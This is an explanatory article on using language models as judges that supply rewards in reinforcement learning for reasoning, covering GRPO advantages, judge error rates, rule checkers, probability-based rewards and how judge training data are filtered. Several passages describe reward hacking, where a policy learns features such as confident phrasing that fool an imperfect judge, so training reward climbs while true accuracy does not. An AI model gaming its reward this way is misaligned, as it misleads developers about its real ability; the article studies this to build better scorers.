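# Language models as judges of reasoning in reinforcement learning: how they are built and how their errors limit training

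## What a judge does in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer rates it with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to improve reasoning in large language models, meaning the ability to work through problems in mathematics, programming and science over many written steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, made the approach popular. The company raised a model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate.

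For many problems, a short program can score the model's solution by comparing its final answer with a stored correct one. Where no such program works well, developers can use a second language model, which reads the solution, often writes a critique of it, and marks the solution right or wrong. Researchers call this second model a generative reward model, a generative verifier or a judge. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, so its mistakes affect what the first model learns.

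### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete solution it samples for a problem is called a rollout. In each training step, the policy attempts every problem in a batch several times. Sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ, and on a moderately difficult problem some are correct and others are not. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 per step. The scorer marks every rollout, usually with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The algorithm then raises the probability of rollouts that scored above the average for their problem and lowers the probability of the rest. The next step uses the updated policy.

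How far a rollout stands above or below average is its advantage. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains, a positive score moves the model's parameters so as to make an output more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra model about as large as the policy just to estimate what the average should be. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the mean reward of the group itself as the baseline. If r is the list of rewards in a group and rᵢ the reward of rollout i, the advantage of that rollout is

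Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. In the usual version every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives this one number, even when the rollout runs to thousands of tokens. GRPO also has two brakes: it limits how much any single update can change the policy, and it penalizes drift away from a frozen earlier copy. Neither brake checks whether the reward was right.

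Suppose the policy attempts a problem four times and only the first attempt is correct. The rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The size of these advantages depends on the implementation, but their signs do not. Code that computes the standard deviation with three in the denominator instead of four gives +1.5 and −0.5, and a variant called Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, gives +0.75 and −0.25.

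*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact form of the update when rewards are only 0 or 1. If k of the G rollouts in a group earn a reward, the update points from the average unrewarded rollout toward the average rewarded one, and its strength scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. The strength peaks when the group splits evenly and falls to zero when all the verdicts agree, because no rollout then scores higher than another.

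Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. Some developers therefore discard these groups. *DAPO* (2025), for example, keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. But this filter uses the scorer's verdicts, so a group in which every rollout is wrong will pass if the scorer mistakenly rewards one of them.

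### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a rule checker. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so a program could find it and compare it with the reference answer (the correct answer stored with the problem). For programming tasks, a compiler ran the submitted code against a set of tests. These checks take little compute and don't involve a second model.

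A discriminative reward model is a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state into a single numerical score. Developers train it either on pairs of solutions, to score the better one higher, or on single solutions labeled correct or incorrect. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists several weaknesses, including that the model gives no reasons for its scores and that the added layer has a different task from the one the language model originally learned, which can make the scores less reliable on unfamiliar material.

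A judge keeps the language model's ability to produce text, so the reward can come from either the verdict it writes or the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a design that combines the two. The judge first reasons through the solution in writing, and the probability of "Yes" after that reasoning becomes the score. Writing first lets the judge redo a calculation before scoring the solution. It also lets developers sample several critiques of one solution and take a majority vote, but the judge must then generate all that text for every rollout.

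Pan and colleagues cite evidence that judges perform better than discriminative models on data unlike their training data. The RLHF Book, the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, reports that judges tend to score lower on benchmarks for reward models. Both statements can be true, because the book mainly discusses predicting which of two chat replies people will prefer, which is a different task from deciding whether an integral is right.

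Judges also differ in the information they receive. A reference-based judge receives the reference answer along with the policy's solution, and mainly has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. A reference-free judge receives only the problem and the solution, so it has to work out whether the answer is right, which on a hard problem may take as much skill as solving it. Reference-free judging is more useful because it works on problems that nobody has solved yet, but it is much harder to do reliably.

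An answer-level judge scores the final answer and gives one verdict per rollout. A step judge, or process reward model, scores each step of the solution or identifies the first wrong one. Their output formats differ little. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained one judge to give a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer, another to mark every step correct or incorrect before a final verdict, and a third to write a rationale before each mark.

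Step scores change how training assigns credit within a rollout. The step-level form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the scores of all steps in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward as its advantage. A bad step therefore lowers the advantage of tokens in and before it, but not of those after it. Answer-level rewards instead reinforce every step of a rollout that reaches the right result, including a faulty one.

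### False positives and false negatives

Every scorer makes mistakes, and they come in two kinds. A false positive is a wrong solution that earns a reward. A false negative is a correct solution that the scorer refuses. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that get through, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct ones that do not. (One minus both rates is Youden's index, which theorists use to predict how fast a policy learns from an unreliable scorer.)

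The group of four rollouts shows what each mistake does to training. As before, only rollout 1 is correct.

| Verdicts | Rewards | Advantages of rollouts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| False positive on rollout 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| False negative on rollout 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Both mistakes | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

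With the false positive, the wrong solution gets the same advantage as the right one, whose advantage falls from +1.73 to +1. With the false negative, the group provides no training signal, so the policy learns nothing from its one success, which may have taken many attempts to find on a hard problem. If both errors occur in the same group, the algorithm reinforces a wrong solution as strongly as it would have reinforced the right one, and makes the right one less likely.

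The false negative in this example only wastes effort because the group had a single correct rollout. If all four rollouts are correct and the scorer rejects one, the rewards are (0, 1, 1, 1) and the rejected solution gets an advantage of −1.73, so the policy moves away from a correct solution. A false positive in a group of four wrong rollouts is worse. The group should produce no update, but the accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the policy moves toward an error. With one false positive among 16 wrong rollouts, the group size that DeepSeek-AI used, the advantage is about +3.87. Groups with no correct rollout are most common on the hardest problems, and there no correct solution is rewarded alongside the false positive.

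Tests of scorers also often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the scorer accepts, which is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Unlike recall and the two error rates, which each describe how the scorer treats either correct or wrong solutions, precision also depends on how often the policy is right. For example, a judge might accept 30% of wrong solutions and reject 15% of correct ones. If half of 100 rollouts are correct, it rewards 42 or 43 correct rollouts and 15 wrong ones, for a precision of about 74%. If only ten are correct, the same judge rewards eight or nine correct rollouts and 27 wrong ones, and precision drops to about 24%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, cites a language-model judge with similar error rates, 33.6% false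 positives and 16.2% false negatives, on MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems.

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off test because a rewarded solution becomes more likely, so the policy samples it more often and is rewarded for it again. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including false positives. If the judge reliably accepts wrong solutions that have some feature, such as a confident opening phrase, the policy can learn to produce that feature instead of doing the mathematics.

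The result is reward hacking, in which the training reward rises without a matching rise in the true reward (the reward an error-free judge would give the same rollouts). The true reward may level off or fall while the training reward keeps climbing. Both cases look healthy to a developer who watches only the training reward, so careful experiments also track a more trustworthy score.

### Why developers want judges

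Where a rule checker works well, it is often a safer choice than a judge, which can mislead the policy. But rule checkers have trouble with answers that can take many forms. A program that compares characters will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, though they are the same number. More careful programs still miss many equivalent answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Another audit found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

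Rule checkers miss more correct answers outside mathematics. Their average recall was 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions, where a correct answer might be a phrase or a short explanation. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this as the reason developers have moved to trained models for more complex subjects. A language model can recognize a paraphrase, and several teams have built compact judges for this task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) mentions two, CompassVerifier and the answer checker from the General Reasoner project.

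Proofs are harder to judge because the statement to prove is known from the start, so there is no final answer to compare. A proof can be written in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every inference. Gupta and Joshi note that this check does not establish that the formal statement captures the problem someone meant to pose. One pipeline that automatically translated answers into formal language before proving them reached a precision of 84.5%. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose need a judge that can read them, but such a judge may object to flaws that are not there. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) points to DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers added a "meta-verification" stage to the judge's training to make its findings more faithful.

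Judges also appeal to developers who care how the policy reached its answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a method that fails on nearly every other fraction. Language models reach correct answers by invalid methods too, and Pan and colleagues give this as the reason researchers began to score individual steps. A rule checker that looks only at the final answer will reward the student's solution, which is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning rather than just correct answers. Only a scorer that reads the working can distinguish this solution from a valid one.

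Researchers take roughly three positions on using language models as judges in reasoning tasks. Some would keep them out of the reward and rely on rules wherever rules can be made to work. Others train judges to assess answers, and a third group trains them to find the step where a solution goes wrong. They disagree about whether a judge that scores well on a fixed test also trains a better policy, whether a judge's errors behave like random noise, when the policy learns to exploit those errors, and whether a judge stays accurate as the policy it trains improves.

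## The case for keeping language-model judges out of the reward

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of its model that learned from reinforcement learning alone, with a reward that had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the reasoning inside the required tags. For reasoning tasks, the company chose not to use neural reward models (scorers that are themselves trained networks) to judge either answers or steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies tend to hack such models in large-scale training, and that retraining the models takes a lot of compute and complicates the whole process.

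The company's own experience of reward hacking came from a different kind of task, writing and other open-ended requests. No rule was available for these, so it trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies and another for safety on 106,000 labeled examples. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. Both models were discriminative, and neither compared answers with a reference, so this experience doesn't necessarily apply to a judge that does.

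The broader argument is that rule checkers make less harmful mistakes than language-model judges. A false positive reinforces an error, while a false negative mostly just leaves a correct answer unrewarded, and rule checkers make almost only false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Huang and colleagues in which rule checkers reached a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, and another test in which a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A policy can also adapt to a rule checker without harm. Some policies learned to put a box around their answers because the checker required one, which does not make their mathematics worse. When a rule checker fails, a developer can usually find the responsible line of code.

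### How a rule checker works and fails

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes three stages in which the program extracts a piece of text, normalizes it and compares it with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is \frac{1}{2}, LaTeX for one half, and the policy's boxed answer is \dfrac{1}{2}, which prints the same fraction larger. The program takes the contents of the box, removes spaces and dollar signs, and may rewrite \dfrac as \frac. One checker in Xin's audit then runs up to three comparisons, testing first whether the two strings are identical, then whether the numbers agree to within one part in 10,000, and then whether SymPy, an algebra library, finds the expressions equal.

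An answer earns a reward only if every stage works. If the program extracts the wrong text or can't parse it, the reward is usually zero. A wrong answer is rewarded only if it happens to match the reference after normalization, and few do. Most errors are therefore correct answers that receive no reward.

Xin's audit started from 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning. Any rejection therefore had to be a mistake, and no one had to grade it. The audit tested each checker only on the kinds of rewrite that the checker claims to handle, so the rows below cover somewhat different inputs.

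| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures (share of all its failures) |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-comparison checker | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

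Many of these failures are trivial. Both settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library, accept \frac{1}{2} and reject the same expression with a period after it. The three-comparison checker crashed or gave up on 12.7% of the inputs and judged all the others correctly. A few lines of code would fix many of these faults, which supports the case for rule-based checkers.

The audit also found one false positive, caused by deliberately loosened rules. The three-comparison checker accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000, because it tolerates a difference of one part in 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The other three checkers accepted no off-by-one answers. Widening a tolerance to admit more correct answers can also admit wrong ones.

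Xin did no training, and policies do not produce these rewrites in equal proportions. The audit therefore shows how checkers can fail, but not how often they fail on real solutions.

### What the rejections cost in training

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured that frequency. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset. Prime Verifier, another popular rule checker, rejected roughly 226,000 of the solutions that had a boxed answer. Two language models regraded these, and the researchers counted a solution as correct only if both models agreed it was. By that test, 87,000 of the rejections (the 38.5% cited earlier) were mistakes. A manual check of 200 of them turned up one error.

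The 38.5% is the share of rejected solutions that were correct, not the false-negative rate. The model wrote about a million solutions, so the checker accepted at most about 775,000. The 87,000 correct solutions it rejected were therefore at least 10% of all correct solutions, which is consistent with the 10.4% above.

The largest group of mistakes involved ordinary language, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came second and notation third, for example an interval such as (−∞, −5) against the inequality k < −5. A programmer can write a rule for the interval, but no list of rules will cover every way to phrase an answer in words. Some cases also depend on how lenient the grader is. The researchers categorized 1.3% as a match for 1.27%, which a strict examiner might not accept.

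To see the effect on training, Xu and colleagues ran GRPO on 5,000 hard problems with eight rollouts each, using Prime Verifier for the reward, and had language models regrade the rollouts afterward. On average, about 20% of rollouts were correct solutions that Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for 35%. The 15% that make up the difference were problems the policy could only just solve, and its correct solutions to them earned no reward.

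The rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary mix of problems, because the team chose problems that a stronger model rarely solved according to Prime Verifier. That filter selects hard problems, but also easy ones whose answers the checker can't parse. Developers who filter for difficulty this way will concentrate false negatives in their own training data.

Developers can avoid the rejections by training only on problems with plain numerical answers, but this can also lower scores. With the same checker, a policy trained on 5,000 such problems averaged 49.18% across four mathematics benchmarks, while one trained on 5,000 problems with messier answers averaged 51.82%. On a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, they scored 53.01% and 58.64%, respectively. The two training sets differed in more than answer format, so format may not explain the whole gap.

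### Asking a small model after a rejection

The team's remedy, TinyV, keeps the rule checker and adds a small judge to review the answers the checker rejects. Answers the checker accepts earn their reward directly. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The researchers trained it on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. A version that writes an analysis before its verdict trained policies about equally well, but a run took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71, so they dropped it.

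TinyV added about 6% to the time per training step. It raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.82% to 54.46%, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.17% to 59.97%. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from the hard-to-check set, which the team had built from problems on which Prime Verifier fails. Its accuracy there rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.2 points on average and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.6. The training problems were also ones with known false negatives, so TinyV had many errors to correct.

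TinyV is a compromise for anyone who wants no judge in the reward. Calling the judge only after the rule checker rejects an answer saves compute, but it protects very little against false positives, because the rule checker rejects nearly every wrong answer, which then goes to the judge. If the rule checker accepts a share a of wrong answers, and the judge accepts a share b of the wrong answers it receives, together they accept a + (1 − a)b, which is roughly b when a is close to zero. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. The policy has less room to manipulate TinyV than most judges, however, because TinyV receives only the extracted answer, not the reasoning.

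### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A developer can also compute the reward from the policy's own probabilities, without any checker. The policy writes its reasoning, the training code puts the reference answer where the policy's answer would go, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to it. That probability should be high if the reasoning has led toward the right result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their version VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. They object to judges because a judge has to be strong to be useful, invites reward hacking and takes up memory throughout training.

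Write x for the question, z for the reasoning, y for the policy's answer, y* for the reference answer and π for the policy. With an ordinary checker, training maximizes the average of a reward that is 1 when y is equivalent to y* and 0 otherwise:

J = E over z of [ E over y of [ 1 if y ≡ y*, else 0 ] ]

Now suppose that exactly one string counts as correct. The inner average is then just the probability that the policy writes that string after its reasoning, which gives the VeriFree objective:

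J = E over z of [ π(y* | x, z) ]

Under that condition, VeriFree gives the same expected reward as exact matching. For example, if a piece of reasoning leads the policy to the reference answer 30% of the time, an exact-match checker gives a reward of 1 in three attempts out of ten and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward varies less because the training code doesn't sample an answer.

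The update has two parts:

∇J = E over z of [ π(y* | x, z) · ( ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y* | x, z) ) ]

VeriFree's training update has two parts. The first makes the reasoning more likely in proportion to its reward. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, also in proportion to the reward. The weighting in the second part matters when the reasoning is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the answer is 6. Two earlier methods would still train the policy at full weight to write 6, which teaches it to contradict its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this case little weight because the reasoning earns a low reward.

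The researchers compared VeriFree with training that used rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, using three sizes of the Qwen3 model. On MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, VeriFree scored 46.9%, 63.5% and 67.2%, and the models trained with the judge scored 47.0%, 63.0% and 65.9%. Nearly equal scores are enough to support leaving the judge out, because VeriFree doesn't need a second model.

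It applies more narrowly than the results suggest, because the training set contained only reference answers shorter than seven tokens. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a policy has a tiny probability of reproducing a long free-form answer exactly, and if it starts with almost no chance of writing the reference answer, it learns nothing from the reward.

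Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, changed the formula to cope with longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely token can sink it. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, but it moves the mean only from 0.537 to 0.550. RLPR uses the mean:

r = (1 / |y*|) · Σ p(token), summed over the tokens of y*

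where |y*| is the number of tokens in the reference answer. Some references are easy to guess from the question alone, so RLPR also computes r′, the same score without any reasoning, and uses r − r′ as the reward, setting negative values to zero. The reward then measures how much the reasoning helped. In place of the filter for unanimous groups, RLPR drops problems whose rewards vary little across rollouts.

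Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical problems and compared the result with other methods on four general and three mathematical benchmarks.

| Source of reward | General benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule checker | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Trained judge (General Reasoner) | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Whole-answer probability (VeriFree) | 52.6 | 49.4 |
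| Mean token probability (RLPR) | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR scored highest, but the second row may be the better evidence for keeping judges out. It shows that a plain rule checker did as well as the trained judge, even on general subjects, where rule checkers reject many correct answers. VeriFree scored lower than the judge here, though it had matched a judge in its creators' own tests. Yu's team had to reproduce VeriFree on an older base model, which may account for some of the difference.

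The team also had people label eight responses to each of 100 problems, and measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one (0.5 is chance). On general problems, the rule checker scored 0.61, the judge 0.69, and RLPR's reward about 0.90. The measure favors graded scores because yes-or-no verdicts leave many responses tied, but the gap is large.

Neither method handles correct paraphrases well. VeriFree is equivalent to exact matching only when there is a single correct string. If the reference is 8/5 and the reasoning leads the policy to write 1.6, the probability of "8/5" may be low, and the rollout then scores lower than others that use the reference's form. A crude string comparison makes the same error more severely, by rejecting the correct answer outright. RLPR's mean limits the effect of any one token, but it may penalize changing "rises" to "increases" about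 as much as changing it to "falls", since each change can alter a single token of the answer.

Zhou and colleagues examined the problem by adding equivalent answers to a set of 12,000 mathematics problems, and found only a slight improvement. But they confirmed the added answers with Math-Verify, so the test left out equivalent answers that a rule-based checker fails to recognize. The test also provides little evidence about answers written in words. Gupta and Joshi conclude from later work that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

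Two later methods try to fix this. *DARL* (2026) encourages alternative answers that are consistent with the reference. It scores higher than RLPR's published results by about 1.8 points on GPQA, a science test, and 7.0 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but shows no gain on MMLU-Pro. AIME answers are whole numbers, so better treatment of paraphrases can't directly explain the largest gain. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) keeps the policy's actual answer and measures how likely the policy would be to produce the reference after giving it. In one example with a reference of 14, the answer 14 earned 0.752, 94 earned almost nothing and 13 earned 0.313. Partial credit makes sense for a loosely worded explanation, but not for a wrong number in a counting problem.

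Neither team trusted rules to measure the benefit of its method, and both also used language-model judges in evaluation. Yu's team found that rule-based scripts misgraded benchmarks that weren't multiple-choice, so they used one language model to grade most tests and GPT-4.1 for the harder ones. Xu's team used a language model to grade its hard-to-check set. Using a judge in evaluation is much safer than putting it in the reward, because the policy never trains on those verdicts.

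### Tasks without a short reference answer

Every method in this section needs a stored answer, and most need a short one. RLPR allows answers as long as a phrase or a sentence, rather than a few tokens, but it doesn't extend to proofs. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common, so the probability of any one proof would not be a sensible reward. An unsolved problem has no reference answer at all. DeepSeek-AI faced a similar limit when rule-based training left R1-Zero weak at writing and open-domain questions, and it used reward models for those tasks.

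These methods also cannot detect bad reasoning behind a right answer, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. A probability reward credits reasoning only for making the reference answer more likely, and an invalid argument that ends with the right number does that as well as a valid one.

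## The case for a trained judge: how it is built and how its training data are filtered

Rule checkers and probability rewards need a reference answer for every problem the policy attempts. A trained judge may need reference answers only during its own training, and developers can then use it on problems that have none. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced the design that later answer judges build on in *Generative Verifiers*. They fine-tuned a language model to predict the verdict as its next token, the same kind of training that had taught it to write. Before then, developers usually trained a discriminative model to score solutions or asked a general-purpose language model to grade them.

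### Scoring a solution by the probability of "Yes"

In the simplest version, the judge reads the problem x, the solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes":

r = p(Yes | x, y, I)

This probability carries more information than the verdict alone. If two solutions both get a "Yes", one at 0.55 and the other at 0.99, the second still ranks higher.

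In the second version, the judge writes a critique v before it answers:

r = p(Yes | x, y, v, I)

A critique can contain mistakes of its own, so the team sampled K critiques, usually 32, and averaged the results:

r = (1/K) · Σ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ, I), summed over the K critiques

If three critiques lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is their average, 0.4. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it does not count verdicts.

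In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution missed the word "each" and calculated a price of $8 for the pair. A discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The judge calculated the correct price of $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

The researchers tested the judge by having it score several solutions that a fixed model wrote for each problem, and they took the highest-scoring solution as the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a single solution was right 73% of the time, and the judge's choice from 16 was right 93.4% of the time. On two string-manipulation tasks, accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%. On harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, the judge trained on GSM8K raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions per problem. A discriminative model needed all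 32 solutions to reach the accuracy that the judge reached with about five.

Most of the advantage came from the critiques. Without them, the judge did about as well as a discriminative model or slightly better. Training also helped, as the fine-tuned judges beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that graded from instructions alone.

None of this shows that the judge would work well as a reward, because no policy is trained on the judge's mistakes when the judge is used only to select answers. Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning with their judge to future work.

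### Collecting and labeling solutions

Developers start by collecting solutions to problems with known answers. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) took 113,000 mathematics problems and sampled eight solutions to each from two different models, because two models should produce a wider range of mistakes than one. A program then compared each final answer with the reference answer and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The judge reads only the finished write-up, because the exploratory reasoning before it can run to thousands of tokens and distract the judge.

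These labels contain the rule checker's errors. The checker labels a correct solution as wrong if its answer is in an unexpected notation, and labels a solution that gets 1/4 by crossing out the sixes in 16/64 as right. Where no rule checker works, the labels have to come from people or from a stronger model.

### Writing the critiques

Training a judge to write a critique before its verdict also requires example critiques. The following training record comes from one of the string tasks in *Generative Verifiers*.

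| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | Sort alphabetically: cell, apple, courage |
| Solution to judge | Compares first letters only and answers "apple, courage, cell" |
| Critique to imitate | The answer has the same words as the problem. "Apple" and "courage" are in the right order. "Courage" and "cell" are not. |
| Verdict to predict | No |

A program wrote this critique, so every line is correct. No program can do this for mathematics, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the critiques. They showed it a second solution that reached the correct answer, which made errors easier to find, and left that solution out of the training record so the judge would learn to work without it. The trained judge still writes an "Expected Answer" line for many steps, but it has to work out that answer itself.

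### Choosing which critiques to keep

The most common filter discards any critique whose verdict contradicts the label. This takes little compute, but a critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. Suppose a model finds the real error in 40% of wrong solutions and guesses on the rest. The filter keeps the 40% and half of the remaining 60%, so three in seven of the critiques it keeps are guesses.

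A critique can also be partly right. In one GSM8K problem, a woman spends four hours writing a song, two recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the time went to editing. The solution correctly adds these up to 7.5 hours, then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The trained judge identified that the division mixes minutes with hours and gave the right verdict. But it also marked the addition as incorrect and gave the same sum as the correction. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep this critique.

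Zhang and colleagues added a second condition, keeping critiques of a solution only if more than half of them agreed with the label. When most critiques contradict a label, the label may be wrong. The condition removes some of the rule checker's errors, but it probably also removes solutions whose mistakes are hard to see.

Telling a critic the right verdict can make its reasoning worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a judge called DeepSeek-GRM, which scores one or more replies to a request. When their model struggled to reach the right verdict, they told it which reply was best and asked for a critique. Some of these critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A worked solution also reveals the verdict, because the critic can check whether the final answers match, but it gives the critic correct steps to compare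 with the ones being judged. The training data for ThinkPRM, a step judge, went through a stricter filter that compares each critique with a label for every step.

If several critiques of the same material reach the right verdict, the developer has to choose among them. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, chose by how confidently the model had written each one. Their score, R*, multiplies two averages:

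R* = (mean probability of the tokens in the critique) × (mean probability of the tokens in the verdict)

If the verdict has a probability of 0.95 in both cases, a critique with a mean token probability of 0.9 scores 0.855 and one with a mean of 0.8 scores 0.76. The developers discard critiques with the wrong verdict and keep the one with the highest R* for each training example. To test the method, they fine-tuned three models on these critiques and, for comparison, on randomly chosen critiques with the right verdict. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two replies.

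| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random choice | Highest R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.30 | 81.85 | 82.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.78 | 84.12 | 84.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.28 | 88.81 | 89.62 |

Fine-tuning on critiques filtered only for the right verdict added between 4 and 11 points, and choosing among them by R* added less than one more. R* favors critiques that reach the verdict fairly directly, but it doesn't measure whether they are true. A model that confidently misreads a step will give its misreading a high score.

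Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, kept the longest critique that reached the right verdict, because longer critiques tend to include more checking and second thoughts. Judges trained on the longest critiques were more accurate on every benchmark than judges trained on the shortest. This doesn't show whether choosing by length is better than choosing by R*, which was compared with random choice. Both judges compare pairs of replies rather than judge whether a single solution is correct, so the gains may differ for mathematics.

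### Balancing the examples

The mix of correct and incorrect examples affects what the judge learns. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a judge of answers to everyday search-engine questions, using human labels for each sentence. About 87% of the answers in their data were correct, so a judge could be right that often by approving everything. When they used reinforcement learning to reward only correct verdicts, the judge became worse at finding errors than it had been after fine-tuning. Both of their error-detection measures improved only when they added a bonus for catching a wrong sentence and a penalty for missing one. Even then, the judge's F1 score on wrong sentences, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.34.

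Duo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. They also favored problems that the two models solved some of the time, because wrong solutions to those problems tend to be nearly right. Other teams filter examples for difficulty by testing how well a model judges them. Liu and colleagues dropped examples that their model judged correctly on every attempt. Hong and colleagues dropped pairs that a stronger model misjudged on all ten attempts, which helped reduce their 10,000 pairs to about 6,000.

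Filters can remove the hardest problems from the judge's training set. If every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, there are no correct ones to balance them with, so the filter drops the problem. This could hurt policy training later, because the policy will still encounter such problems, and false positives do the most harm on them.

### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning on the selected critiques, many developers train the judge by reinforcement learning as well. The judge takes the place of the policy in this stage. It writes several critiques of the same solution, each ending in a verdict, and earns

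r = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

The labels are already fixed, so this stage doesn't need another judge. Duo and colleagues started at this stage, without first training the model to imitate critiques, because they used a model that could already reason at length. As in policy training, every token of the critique gets credit for the final verdict, so a wrong reason that leads to the right verdict becomes more likely.

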